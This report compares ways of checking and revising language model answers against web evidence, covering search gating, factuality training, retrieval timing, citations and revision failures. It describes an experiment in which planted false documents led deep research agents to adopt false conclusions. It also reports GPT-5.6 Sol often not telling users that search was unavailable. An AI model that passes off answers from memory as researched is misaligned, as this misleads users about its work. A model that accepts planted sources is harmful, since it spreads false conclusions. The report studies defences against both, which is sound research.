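Suppose a draft has 20 claims and 4 of them are wrong. A gate flags 8 claims for searching, 3 wrong and 5 correct, and leaves the other 12 unchanged, including the fourth error. The table compares this with searching for every claim, at one cent per search, for a perfect and an imperfect editor. The perfect editor fixes every error it has evidence about. The imperfect one fixes half of those errors and introduces errors into 5% of the correct claims it checks.

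| | Search all 20 claims | Search the 8 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Errors left by a perfect editor | 0 | 1 |
| Errors left by an imperfect editor | 2.8 | 2.75 |

With a perfect editor, the gate saves 12 cents but leaves one error, so precision ends at 95% instead of 100%. The gate does not reduce accuracy with the imperfect editor, because 11 claims that were already right are never sent for editing. This is an argument for gating, and it is consistent with FIRE's lower rate of false alarms.

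But the totals don't show that the surviving error is the one the model was surest of. No later step will repair it, because a claim that wasn't searched has no evidence to contradict it. The problem is worse with larger models, because more of their remaining errors are the stable kind that Tan and colleagues studied. If three of the four errors were stable and the gate flagged only the other one, precision would rise only from 80% to 85%, and the buyer would have paid for retrieval but lost most of its benefit.

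Switching to a different uncertainty score from the same model helps little. In Tan's tests, scores based on the probability of the answer ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 on stable errors, where 0.5 is chance, and from 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. It helps more to add a second model. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on one model's internal activations, then added the activations of another model reading the same answer. This raised the average score for stable errors from about 0.75 to 0.83 on question sets that the classifier hadn't trained on. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped somewhat, but the method needs labelled examples and open models.

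Self-checking therefore complements retrieval when the model's errors are mostly guesses that change from one attempt to the next, or when the budget covers only some of the claims and the pipeline has to choose which to search first. It hides errors when the model has learned something false or out of date, such as a common misconception or the name of an official who left office after its training ended. Claims about current office-holders, prices and laws should go to search even when the model's confidence is high. For the rest, a developer can estimate how many errors the gate misses by searching a random sample of the claims it lets through without a search.

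## Can the retrieval be paid for once, in training?

Training can only partly replace retrieval. It can produce a smaller editor that costs less to run than RARR's, but the pipeline still has to search for every answer. Training can also reduce the false claims in the draft itself, without any search. However, a model trained this way still gives no sources, learns few new facts, and can't correct a particular wrong answer.

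### A small editor trained on invented errors

EFEC's builders had few false claims paired with corrections, so they trained their editor on claims with hidden words. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, had a large model invent the errors instead. They started from about 6,000 questions and took four steps:

1. Search the web for each question and keep up to four relevant passages.
2. Have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summarise the passages, which gives a text that the evidence supports.
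3. Have the same model corrupt the summary, following examples of typical hallucinations such as wrong dates, names and numbers.
4. Train a small model, T5-large, to recover the original summary from the corrupted one and the passages.

According to the summary in one example, the Detroit Lions had appointed Dan Campbell head coach, and he had 23 years of NFL experience. The corrupted version changed his job to assistant coach and his experience to 19 years. If a question had fewer than four relevant passages, the researchers added irrelevant ones so that the editor would learn to ignore them. Each example cost about 4 cents, and the whole set cost about $250.

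On RARR's test drafts, PURR outscored RARR by 72.2 to 67.2 on factual answers, 62.3 to 59.6 on reasoning, and 47.7 to 42.2 in conversation. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the automatic attribution and preservation scores. PURR took about 2 seconds per draft on a single graphics card, while RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's AI chips. PURR reads all the snippets together and edits once, so it avoids RARR's long series of checks.

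PURR also uses a small trained model to write the queries, so it needs no calls to a large model, though it doesn't reduce the search fees. How soon it recovers its $250 training cost depends on the large model it replaces. At late-2026 prices, RARR's tokens cost about $0.30 per draft with an expensive model, so PURR would recover its training cost after roughly 800 drafts, ignoring the cost of running the small models. With a cheap model, the tokens cost under half a cent per draft, and it would take more than 60,000 drafts.

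Most of the remaining errors also came from searching. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues examined 20 factual answers that still had little support after editing. They blamed the search itself for 45% of these failures, the queries for 35% and the editor for only 5%, or one case. In that case, the draft credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence described one operation in Switzerland in 1500 and another in 1610. PURR changed the place and date of Sims's operation to the UK in 1610, and the attribution score rose from 0 to 0.20.

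### Training the model to prefer its better drafts

Training can also change the model that writes the drafts. The developer has it write several answers to each question, scores them for factuality, and trains it to favour the high-scoring ones. The scores can come from retrieved evidence or from agreement among the model's own samples. Either way, the developer does the scoring only during training.

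*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares the two signals directly. Both versions use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One version ranked the responses by FActScore, which checks their claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it 20 times, and ranked the responses by how much those answers agreed. If 70% of the answers give 1955 as a birth year and 30% give 1953, the expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

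The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training set. The figures come from the final version of Tian and colleagues (2024), which had about twice as many test subjects as the first version.

| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
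| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Preferences from confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |

Retrieved evidence gave a larger gain than the confidence signal on both tasks. In biographies, it also increased the number of correct claims, while the confidence signal slightly reduced that number. The model probably learned which kinds of claim it tends to get right, since the training examples were about other people and can't have taught it the new correct claims.

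The comparison somewhat favours the preferences based on Wikipedia, because FActScore was used both to choose their training pairs and to score the results. The gains were much smaller for the chat version of Llama 2, which is closer to what people use. Preferences based on Wikipedia raised its share of correct claims in biographies from 77.4% to 82.1%, and preferences based on confidence raised it to between 78.4% and 79.5%.

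Later work made the agreement signal stronger and easier to compute. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ACPO. The model answers each question 30 times, and a small program groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds 1 to its answer's score if its group contains at least one other sentence, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair for DPO.

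Once the 30 answers exist, choosing a pair takes 3.3 seconds. It took between 922 and 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 verified the claims instead. For all 2,097 training questions, a single process would need about two hours with the faster method and at least three weeks with GPT-4.

The researchers compared ACPO with FactAlign, which trains on labels from a Wikipedia-based checker. Each cell gives factual precision, then the approximate number of supported claims per answer.

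| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8%, 97 | 83.3%, 100 | 82.1%, 118 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9%, 34 | 57.1%, 32 | 58.0%, 39 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0%, 70 | 81.2%, 92 | 84.6%, 60 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7%, 37 | 47.1%, 48 | 51.8%, 35 |

ACPO's precision was 1.95 points higher on average, but with Phi-3 this lead came from leaving out correct claims. Phi-3's samples were less consistent with one another, so short answers avoided more penalties and ACPO tended to favor them. With Llama 3, ACPO produced the largest number of supported claims on both tests. FactAlign also uses a different training algorithm, so this comparison tests the two signals less directly than Tian's does.

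A second round of ACPO training made Phi-3's answers more consistent but lowered their precision on biographies from 51.8% to 48.2%. The researchers suspect overfitting. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, because ACPO rewards a false claim if the samples share it.

### Reinforcement learning with search-verified rewards

The DPO experiments used answers collected before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and a program scores each one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and checked its claims with Google Search. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, the reward is

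*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *W*

where *W* is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* control how much detail and relevance count.

The first term alone encourages short answers. Ten supported claims out of ten score 10/11 = 0.91, while 40 out of 50 score 40/51 = 0.78. Rewarding detail can encourage irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Training with rewards for precision and detail but not relevance raised precision from 45.0% to 74.5% across six tests, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time.

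The main version of the reinforcement learning rewarded precision and relevance. Precision rose to 68.1%, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The relevance term explains part of that gap, because with reinforcement learning on precision alone, the judge preferred the new answers 43.5% of the time.

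Searches make this kind of training expensive. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 33 searches per answer for the same type of checker. Training on about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each, would need over 500,000 searches, or about $5,300 at $10 per 1,000. RARR could check 53,000 drafts for the same search fee. Meta's researchers also used 32 high-end graphics cards just to extract and verify claims.

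One way to reduce the number of searches during training is to search once per question and reuse the results. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, stored up to ten web pages for each training question. A model then compared each whole answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A reward based on the share of supported claims cut it to 40.6% but did more damage to the model's general usefulness as a chatbot.

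Li and colleagues went further and removed search from the reinforcement learning. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims with a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for that question. Both the supported and refuted claims serve as training data for a small model that estimates whether a claim is true. During training, the main model earns rewards for covering the checklist accurately and for making claims that the small model rates as true. The preparation takes 20 hours, and developers can reuse the results in later training runs.

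This method raised the FActScore of the base 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has had no chat training, from 46.8% to 61.2%. CoVe, in which the model checks its own draft by asking questions about it, left the score at 46.0%. The ordinary chat version already scored 61.1%, and the method added only 3.9 points. The larger benefit for the chat version was more detail, with recall on LongFact rising from 0.41 to 0.69 and precision from 0.79 to 0.81.

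### Learning to say less

A reward for accuracy alone teaches a model to avoid errors by making fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small reasoning models in *From Refuse to Richness*. They listed the key points that a good answer to each question should cover, then trained the models with different rewards.

| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
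|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| | Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| | Support, key points and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone cut the second model's coverage by more than half. Adding key points and relevance to the reward restored the coverage, but support then improved by about 14 points less with Qwen3-4B and 13 points less with the DeepSeek model.

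Answers can get shorter without losing much correct information. After training with the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. This result depended on a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers.

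These gains may not carry over well to other tests. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retested the all-or-nothing reward and a reward based on supported claims, using F1@K, which also counts how much correct information an answer contains. Either reward changed Qwen3-8B's average of 65.6 by at most half a point, but added about 6.5 points to Llama 3.1 8B's score of 61.5.

Luo and colleagues did better by training models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable parts out of the answer. They used web search to create the training labels. Their method raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama 3.1 8B to 71.8, though the scores they compared these with came from their own runs of the rival methods.

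### What a trained model still lacks

Training of this kind mostly changes which facts a model states and adds little new knowledge. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", training led it to do so on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a similar limit with biographies written from memory, almost all of which contained unsupported claims whichever reward they used in training.

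The model also can't state facts newer than its training data unless the developer retrains it. These methods don't produce an attribution report either, so a reader has no snippets to check.

Training can't repair a particular answer. After Meta's training, about 32% of the Llama model's claims still had no support, and the text doesn't show which ones. Customers of a closed model may not be able to train it at all, but RARR and PURR can revise a draft from any model.

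A developer who controls the model can still use training to reduce the cost of searching later. At one search per claim and a cent per search, checking one of Qwen3-8B's biographies would cost 30 cents before training and about 14 cents after. The questions the model declines to answer are also obvious candidates for retrieval.

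## Is it better to retrieve before writing than after?

Retrieving before or during writing is usually better when a developer controls the model that writes the answer. In the closest comparison, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary retrieval scored 2 to 6 points higher than a method that drafted an answer and then rewrote it from evidence. Revising afterwards is the only option for text that already exists, and it can also catch errors that remain after a model has searched.

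### The case for revising afterwards

Ni Lao, a co-author of RARR, explained the reasoning behind its design in a talk transcribed in Dejan's *I think Google got it wrong with “Generate → Ground” approach*. A large model can often produce the outline of a good answer even when it lacks the facts. If a user asks for the marathon world record, the model can respond with a time, a runner, a place and a date, but it may get the hours and minutes right and the seconds wrong. Lao treated the draft as a plan for the ideal answer in which only the facts need fixing, but conceded that this assumption "might not hold that well".

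A draft also gives the search more information to use. The write-first systems in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) search on the question and answer together. According to Huang, a complete draft contains more relationships that can guide a search, but also more unsupported assumptions.

RARR also works on text from any source, including paragraphs that an employee wrote, and its small edits keep most of that text.

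Giving a model evidence before it writes doesn't guarantee that it will use the evidence well. In experiments that Huang reviews, models' performance changed with the position of the relevant passage in a long prompt. A checker that compares one claim with one snippet reads much less text, so it should be less likely to miss the evidence.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents among the sources available to deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. Five models with search had each identified every planted document as misleading when they checked it separately. But when three of the same models ran the agents, a single planted document led them to adopt its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. The gap between checking and research is partly a result of how the documents were selected, because the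 researchers kept only those that all five models had rejected. Even so, a model that can identify a false document may still rely on it in the middle of a long task.

### The case for retrieving first

A model given evidence before it writes is less likely to base its answer on a false premise. Suppose a user asks why a minister resigned, when the prime minister had dismissed her. A model writing from memory might produce three paragraphs on her reasons for leaving. Correcting individual claims won't fix this draft, because the answer needs a different outline, and RARR rejects edits that large. The draft can also influence the model that revises it. In experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, a confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered accuracy even when the evidence contained the right one.

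Evidence that arrives late may also get less scrutiny. When Zhu and colleagues introduced the false documents at the start of the research, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% when the documents were introduced just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a bad source early can still find others that contradict it. RARR usually has one snippet per query and no later search, so it can't do this.

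Dejan, a search marketing firm, makes two other arguments for retrieving first. One is that a second pass takes time. Lao agreed that RARR would be slower, though the team hadn't measured by how much. The other is that if a search before writing finds nothing, the system can detect this early and report it.

The second advantage depends on the system noticing that the search failed, but a web search nearly always returns something. A single poor query can leave a retrieve-first answer with no useful evidence. RARR writes several queries, so one bad query usually affects only one part of the draft. Dejan exaggerates in claiming that it makes the whole response fail. But a missed query in RARR can leave a false claim in the text without any warning to the reader.

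Yan and colleagues note that retrieve-first systems performed well in an early evaluation but needed a full set of training examples. Current models can read passages in a prompt without special training, so the need for training examples is no longer a good reason to write first.

### Checking evidence during writing

A system can also check each sentence before the model writes the next one. EWE, short for Explicit Working Memory, does this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, describe these steps:

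1. Search on the user's question and store the passages in a memory that the model draws on as it writes.
2. When the model finishes a sentence, search on the question and that sentence together, and add any relevant passages to the memory.
3. At regular intervals, split the new sentence into claims and check them against Google results.
4. If a claim is false, add the correct information to the memory, delete the sentence, and have the model write it again.

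In one example, the model writes that the bird of paradise plant prefers a dry atmosphere. The checker finds that it thrives in 60% to 70% humidity, and the model rewrites the sentence before continuing. This keeps later sentences from building on the mistake, which can happen when checking starts only after the draft is finished.

EWE stores each passage as the internal values the model computes when processing the text. It processes the passages separately, so it can replace one without reprocessing the others. EWE requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send text to a hosted model can't use it.

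Chen, Li and colleagues compared EWE with several other methods on four sets of questions. Ordinary retrieval put ten passages in the prompt before the model wrote. CoVe with retrieval used retrieved passages to check and rewrite a whole draft. The scores are F1@K, where *K* is the median number of claims for each question set. The last column is the average of all four sets.

| Method | LongFact, 70B | FAVA, 70B | AlpacaFact, 70B | Biographies, 70B | Average, 8B |
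|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
| CoVe | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| CoVe with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 | 44.2 |
| DRAGIN | 71.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 55.8 |
| EWE | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 57.0 |

Ordinary retrieval beat CoVe with retrieval on every dataset with both models. The researchers attribute CoVe's low scores to its short answers, which had high precision but left out too much. The result is good evidence against rewriting a whole draft, but weaker evidence against searching after drafting. The researchers didn't test RARR, whose small edits might have lost less content.

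EWE beat ordinary retrieval by 0.9 to 5.9 points with the larger model and by 0.8 to 1.6 points with the smaller one. The researchers suspect the smaller model is less able to use the feedback. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that small models correct themselves only with a strong external checker.

EWE's lead may come partly from how it was scored. EWE checks sentences with the same claim extractor and verifier that later score the answer, a bias that also affected FactCorrector's results. Its checker could also search Google, while ordinary retrieval used a fixed collection of web pages and Wikipedia, so the methods differed in their evidence as well as their timing. The automatic verdicts agreed with human raters about as well on EWE's sentences as on those from ordinary retrieval, which is some reassurance about the scoring, but that test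 had only 95 usable labels.

EWE did not make the answers less helpful. When GPT-4o compared EWE's answers with those Llama 70B wrote without retrieval, it chose EWE's about half the time. Against the same baseline, it chose answers from ordinary retrieval 37% to 49% of the time and answers from CoVe with retrieval 23% to 32% of the time.

### Adding citations during or after writing

Some experiments test timing on the narrower task of choosing a source for each statement. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add citations to a finished text, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human raters found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterward and 69% of those with citations added during writing. But neither approach was reliable, since 37% of the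 first group and 41% of the second contained a citation that was made up or came from outside the reference collection.

The table gives the main automatic results. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

| Dataset | Coverage: during writing | After | Correctness: during writing | After |
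|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing in most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most. The second recommendation relies on FEVER scores that don't fit the paper's own definitions. The paper defines recall in nearly the same way as coverage, and with a recall of 27%, correctness couldn't exceed 43%. The two approaches also used different systems, so timing may not explain all of the large difference on ALCE. Separately from timing, adding retrieval to a model that cited while writing raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

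Adding citations after writing seems to help weak models most. In *AGRaME* (2024), a method that did this clearly beat the citations that models with 4 and 7 billion parameters wrote themselves. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) tested removing a model's citations and adding new ones wherever a source was similar enough to the statement. This helped only models that cited poorly, and it lowered citation precision and recall for models that already cited well. A citation added later may also give a false impression of where the answer came from.

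### Frontier models with search on and off

By late 2026, leading models could search, read the results and search again before finishing an answer, so the choice was no longer just between one search before writing and a round of searches afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many programs that use the models through the API do not. OpenAI tested GPT-5's thinking version with and without browsing, using an older model, o3, to list the claims in each answer and check them on the web. The error rates come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

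| Questions | Claims wrong without search | Claims wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, people, places and other objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed nearly three quarters of the errors in biographies but only about 40% of those on LongFact, where there were few to begin with. On LongFact's questions about people, places and other objects, the choice of model mattered more than search, as GPT-5 without search made far fewer errors than o3 with it. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which quotes *Nature*, o3 got 7.9% of claims wrong without search and 5.1% with it. In another test without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, so a model that is usually right about facts may still need search to cite sources for them correctly.

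Error rates were higher in ordinary use. With search on, GPT-5's thinking version got 4.5% of claims wrong on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. These figures are approximate, because human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did.

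OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with search in five areas, including law, finance and news. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, cites Mashable for overall rates of 10.9% without search and 5.8% with it. The gap may arise because one source counts claims and the other counts responses. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* makes the same distinction and tells users to double-check answers for anything critical, even though the model had search in its test.

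Harder questions leave many more errors even with search, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on HalluHard showed.

OpenAI's system card for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is less useful for judging the value of search because its section on hallucinations doesn't compare answers with and without search. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, but warns that the error rates on these difficult conversations don't represent normal use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests.

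OpenAI also gave the models tasks that normally need search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that search was unavailable. Without that warning, a user who expects the model to search could mistake an answer from memory for a researched one.

### Revising answers that already used search

A second pass can still improve a search-based answer, but the gain may be small. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested this on 6,000 questions that required a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. After answering, the model could request up to two more paragraphs and answer again. It wasn't told whether its first answer was right. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 54.0% to 56.2%, with 211 new matches and 83 lost ones. The second pass increased the number of model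 calls by 37% and made no clear difference on one of the three question sets.

Long research reports contain more claims to check after writing. *Wyvern* (2026) describes a research system that retrieves evidence, writes a report, and then checks each claim against the sources cited for it. The system starts with summaries of those sources and reads the full text only if a claim seems unsupported. It revises imprecise claims, removes any others that fail the check, and updates the headings to fit the remaining text. Reusing the cited sources avoids new searches, but the check can miss errors that come from a misleading source.

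*DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes that checking only citations can also miss claims that have no citation and false claims that the cited source supports. Its fact-checker therefore searches for new evidence on statements throughout the report, whether or not they have citations. It also considers the surrounding passage and the original task, so claims should be less likely to lose their context. It evaluates reports but doesn't correct them.

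Zhu and colleagues also tested correction after writing. One of their agents, DeerFlow, wrote a report from sources that included false documents, and the same model then searched again and revised the report claim by claim. They compared this with prompting the agent from the start to verify its evidence. The table shows the range of results across three models.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
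|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify during research | 37–57% |
| Revision afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction with revision worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, the instruction alone gave 57%, revision alone 58%, and both together 62%. The revising agent searched the same sources as the first agent, including the false documents, so it could find and accept them again. The test was deliberately hard, since the false documents looked like papers from respected institutions and the score covered only one planted conclusion per report. A second pass could search a separate, trusted collection instead, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether that would work better.

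## When does revision make an answer worse?

Revision makes an answer worse when it damages more true claims than it fixes false ones. This damage can start at any step, from the search to the final rewrite. In a human evaluation, FactCorrector corrected about two-thirds of the wrong claims but fully preserved only about three-fifths of the right ones. Automatic scores can rise even when revision damages true claims, because most of them count only the claims that remain.

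### Evidence that answers a different question

In one of RARR's test drafts, the American police series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from September 1988 to May 1992. NBC was correct, but RARR's search found a page inviting viewers to watch the series on MeTV, which shows reruns. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV and kept the dates, so the revised text wrongly placed the series on MeTV in 1988. Gao and colleagues present this as a case of misleading evidence.

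Neither of RARR's safeguards stopped the edit. If the agreement model's query was only about which channel aired the series, the model compared the answers NBC and MeTV without taking the year into account. The limit on edit size didn't block the change either, because replacing NBC with MeTV changes only four characters. A query that included the period, such as "Which network aired *In the Heat of the Night* in 1988?", would have made the rerun page easier to reject.

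Another draft gave 1745 as the year "God Save the Queen" became the British national anthem. According to the Britannica snippet, people described the song as a national anthem in 1825, and RARR changed the year to 1825. Gao and colleagues count this as a correct revision, since 1745 was only the year of the first performance. But a description from 1825 doesn't show that the song became the anthem that year.

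Filtering the retrieved pages reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that grades each page for relevance and discards those that fail. A judging model compared the pipeline's answers with those that Llama 3.1 8B gave from memory. The pipeline won 365 of 586 comparisons and lost 65. In about nine of the losses, a page had passed the filter but led the model to a side topic.

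### Sources that disagree, or only seem to agree

RARR keeps one snippet per query, so its editor usually has only one outside source for each fact. In a study that Huang reviews, models readily accepted a coherent account that contradicted their training when it was their only outside source.

RARR's attribution score counts a claim as supported if at least one source supports it, even if other sources contradict it. Gao and colleagues call this rule "permissive" and suggest that some uses need a stricter one, under which no source may contradict the claim. But under a stricter rule, one unreliable page could disqualify a true statement.

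Weighing several sources against one another works only if they are independent. Huang warns that several retrieved copies may come from one article. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a page contradicts it with probability 0.8. In the simplified arithmetic used earlier for FactCorrector, the claim's probability falls to 20%. Three independent pages would lower it to

0.2³ / (0.2³ + 0.8³) = 1.5%

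If all three pages repeat the same report, the probability should stay near 20%, but a system that treats them as independent evidence will estimate it at 1.5%. FactCorrector drops duplicate passages, but it would probably keep a reworded copy.

Source labels on each account are a partial remedy. ASTUTE RAG, a system in Huang's review, keeps such labels and groups compatible accounts. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another. A model with labels still has to determine which sources are reliable. FactCorrector does part of this in advance by giving less reliable sources a lower starting probability. Haque's pipeline searches trusted collections on the subject before the open web, but the researchers didn't test this step separately.

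A pipeline can also require its models to agree before it edits, as Xie and Ni's MECV does. If one of its two models rates a contradiction at 0.9 and the other at 0.05, the average of 0.475 is just below the threshold, so MECV leaves the claim unchanged. Even so, three evaluators rated the factual reliability of 50 summaries at 4.08 out of 5 after MECV, up from 3.72. That gain is surprisingly large for a system that left most summaries unchanged. If it had edited a tenth of them, the edited summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each.

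Deliberately false pages are harder to handle, because the people who write them can make them look independent and well sourced. In the deep research tests by Zhu and colleagues, a single planted document changed the conclusion of more than half the reports. Such pages also cost much less to write than to check, as VEX-Bench showed. Neither experiment measured how often an ordinary search returns a deliberately false page. Searching only a trusted collection avoids most of them.

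### Questions with a false premise

One question Haque and colleagues used was about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. Their pipeline found pages about his 2022 win, missed that this was his first, and confirmed a second. About 14 of the 65 losses involved this kind of mistake. Some of these questions asked which post a person held during a period when the search found no record, and the model inferred an answer from other parts of their career.

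A search on a false premise tends to find pages about the nearest true event. These pages share names and many words with the question, so they easily pass a relevance filter. Removing RARR's limit on edit size wouldn't be enough to fix a draft based on the false premise. Haque's pipeline writes a new answer after searching, and that answer was still based on the premise.

The researchers propose checking whether a question is answerable before searching. A model that checks from memory would miss a false premise if it had never learned the fact that contradicts it. Searching for the premise itself would be safer. If a draft claims that Messi won his second World Cup in 2022, the query "How many World Cups had Messi won by the end of 2022?" would test it.

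Such a check must also avoid rejecting good questions. Haque and colleagues report 116 correct denials on one set of 150 questions, but they also say that only 39% of the questions, or about 59, had a false or unresolved premise. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the pipeline also declined many ordinary questions. Even a justified denial can be a poor answer. In about 12 of the losses, the judge preferred a more direct answer to the pipeline's long, hedged reply.

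### Corrections that leave other claims behind

Revision can make a wrong but consistent answer contradict itself. RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. It handles one query at a time, and a query about the number of fingers doesn't lead it to check the conclusion. Later queries are unlikely to help, because few web pages discuss how many hands a cartoon character needs to count.

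When a draft describes the wrong person, more of its claims need fixing. One biography of the ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes described a footballer. When Kim and colleagues ran SERC on it without the identity check, SERC corrected the date of birth and the profession but left the football career in place. A reader who checks those two facts will find them correct, which makes the invented career easier to believe.

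The identity check would have made SERC start again, but it works only if the search finds the right person. If the first results were about a footballer with the same name, SERC would discard a correct biography of the ornithologist. Adding details from the draft to the query would help distinguish the two men, unless those details were wrong.

When SERC corrects a fact, it updates only the dependent claims from the same sentence. Homer Simpson's fingers and the conclusion about his hands are in different sentences, so that update would miss the contradiction. SERC could still catch it when rewriting the later sentence, because the model's prompt includes the earlier ones. For RARR, Gao and colleagues suggest further editing for logical coherence. That pass would need no new searches, since the contradiction can be found from the revised text alone.

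### Counting the true claims that a revision loses

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had annotators compare 30 answers to popular questions with FactCorrector's revisions, claim by claim. On average, an original answer had 4.4 correct claims and 2.3 that were wrong or unverified.

| Claims in the original answer | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unverified | Corrected | 67.4% |
| | Not corrected, or corrected wrongly | 26.4% |
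| | Overcorrected | 3.3% |
| Correct | Fully preserved | 60.9% |
| | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| | Not preserved | 27.7% |

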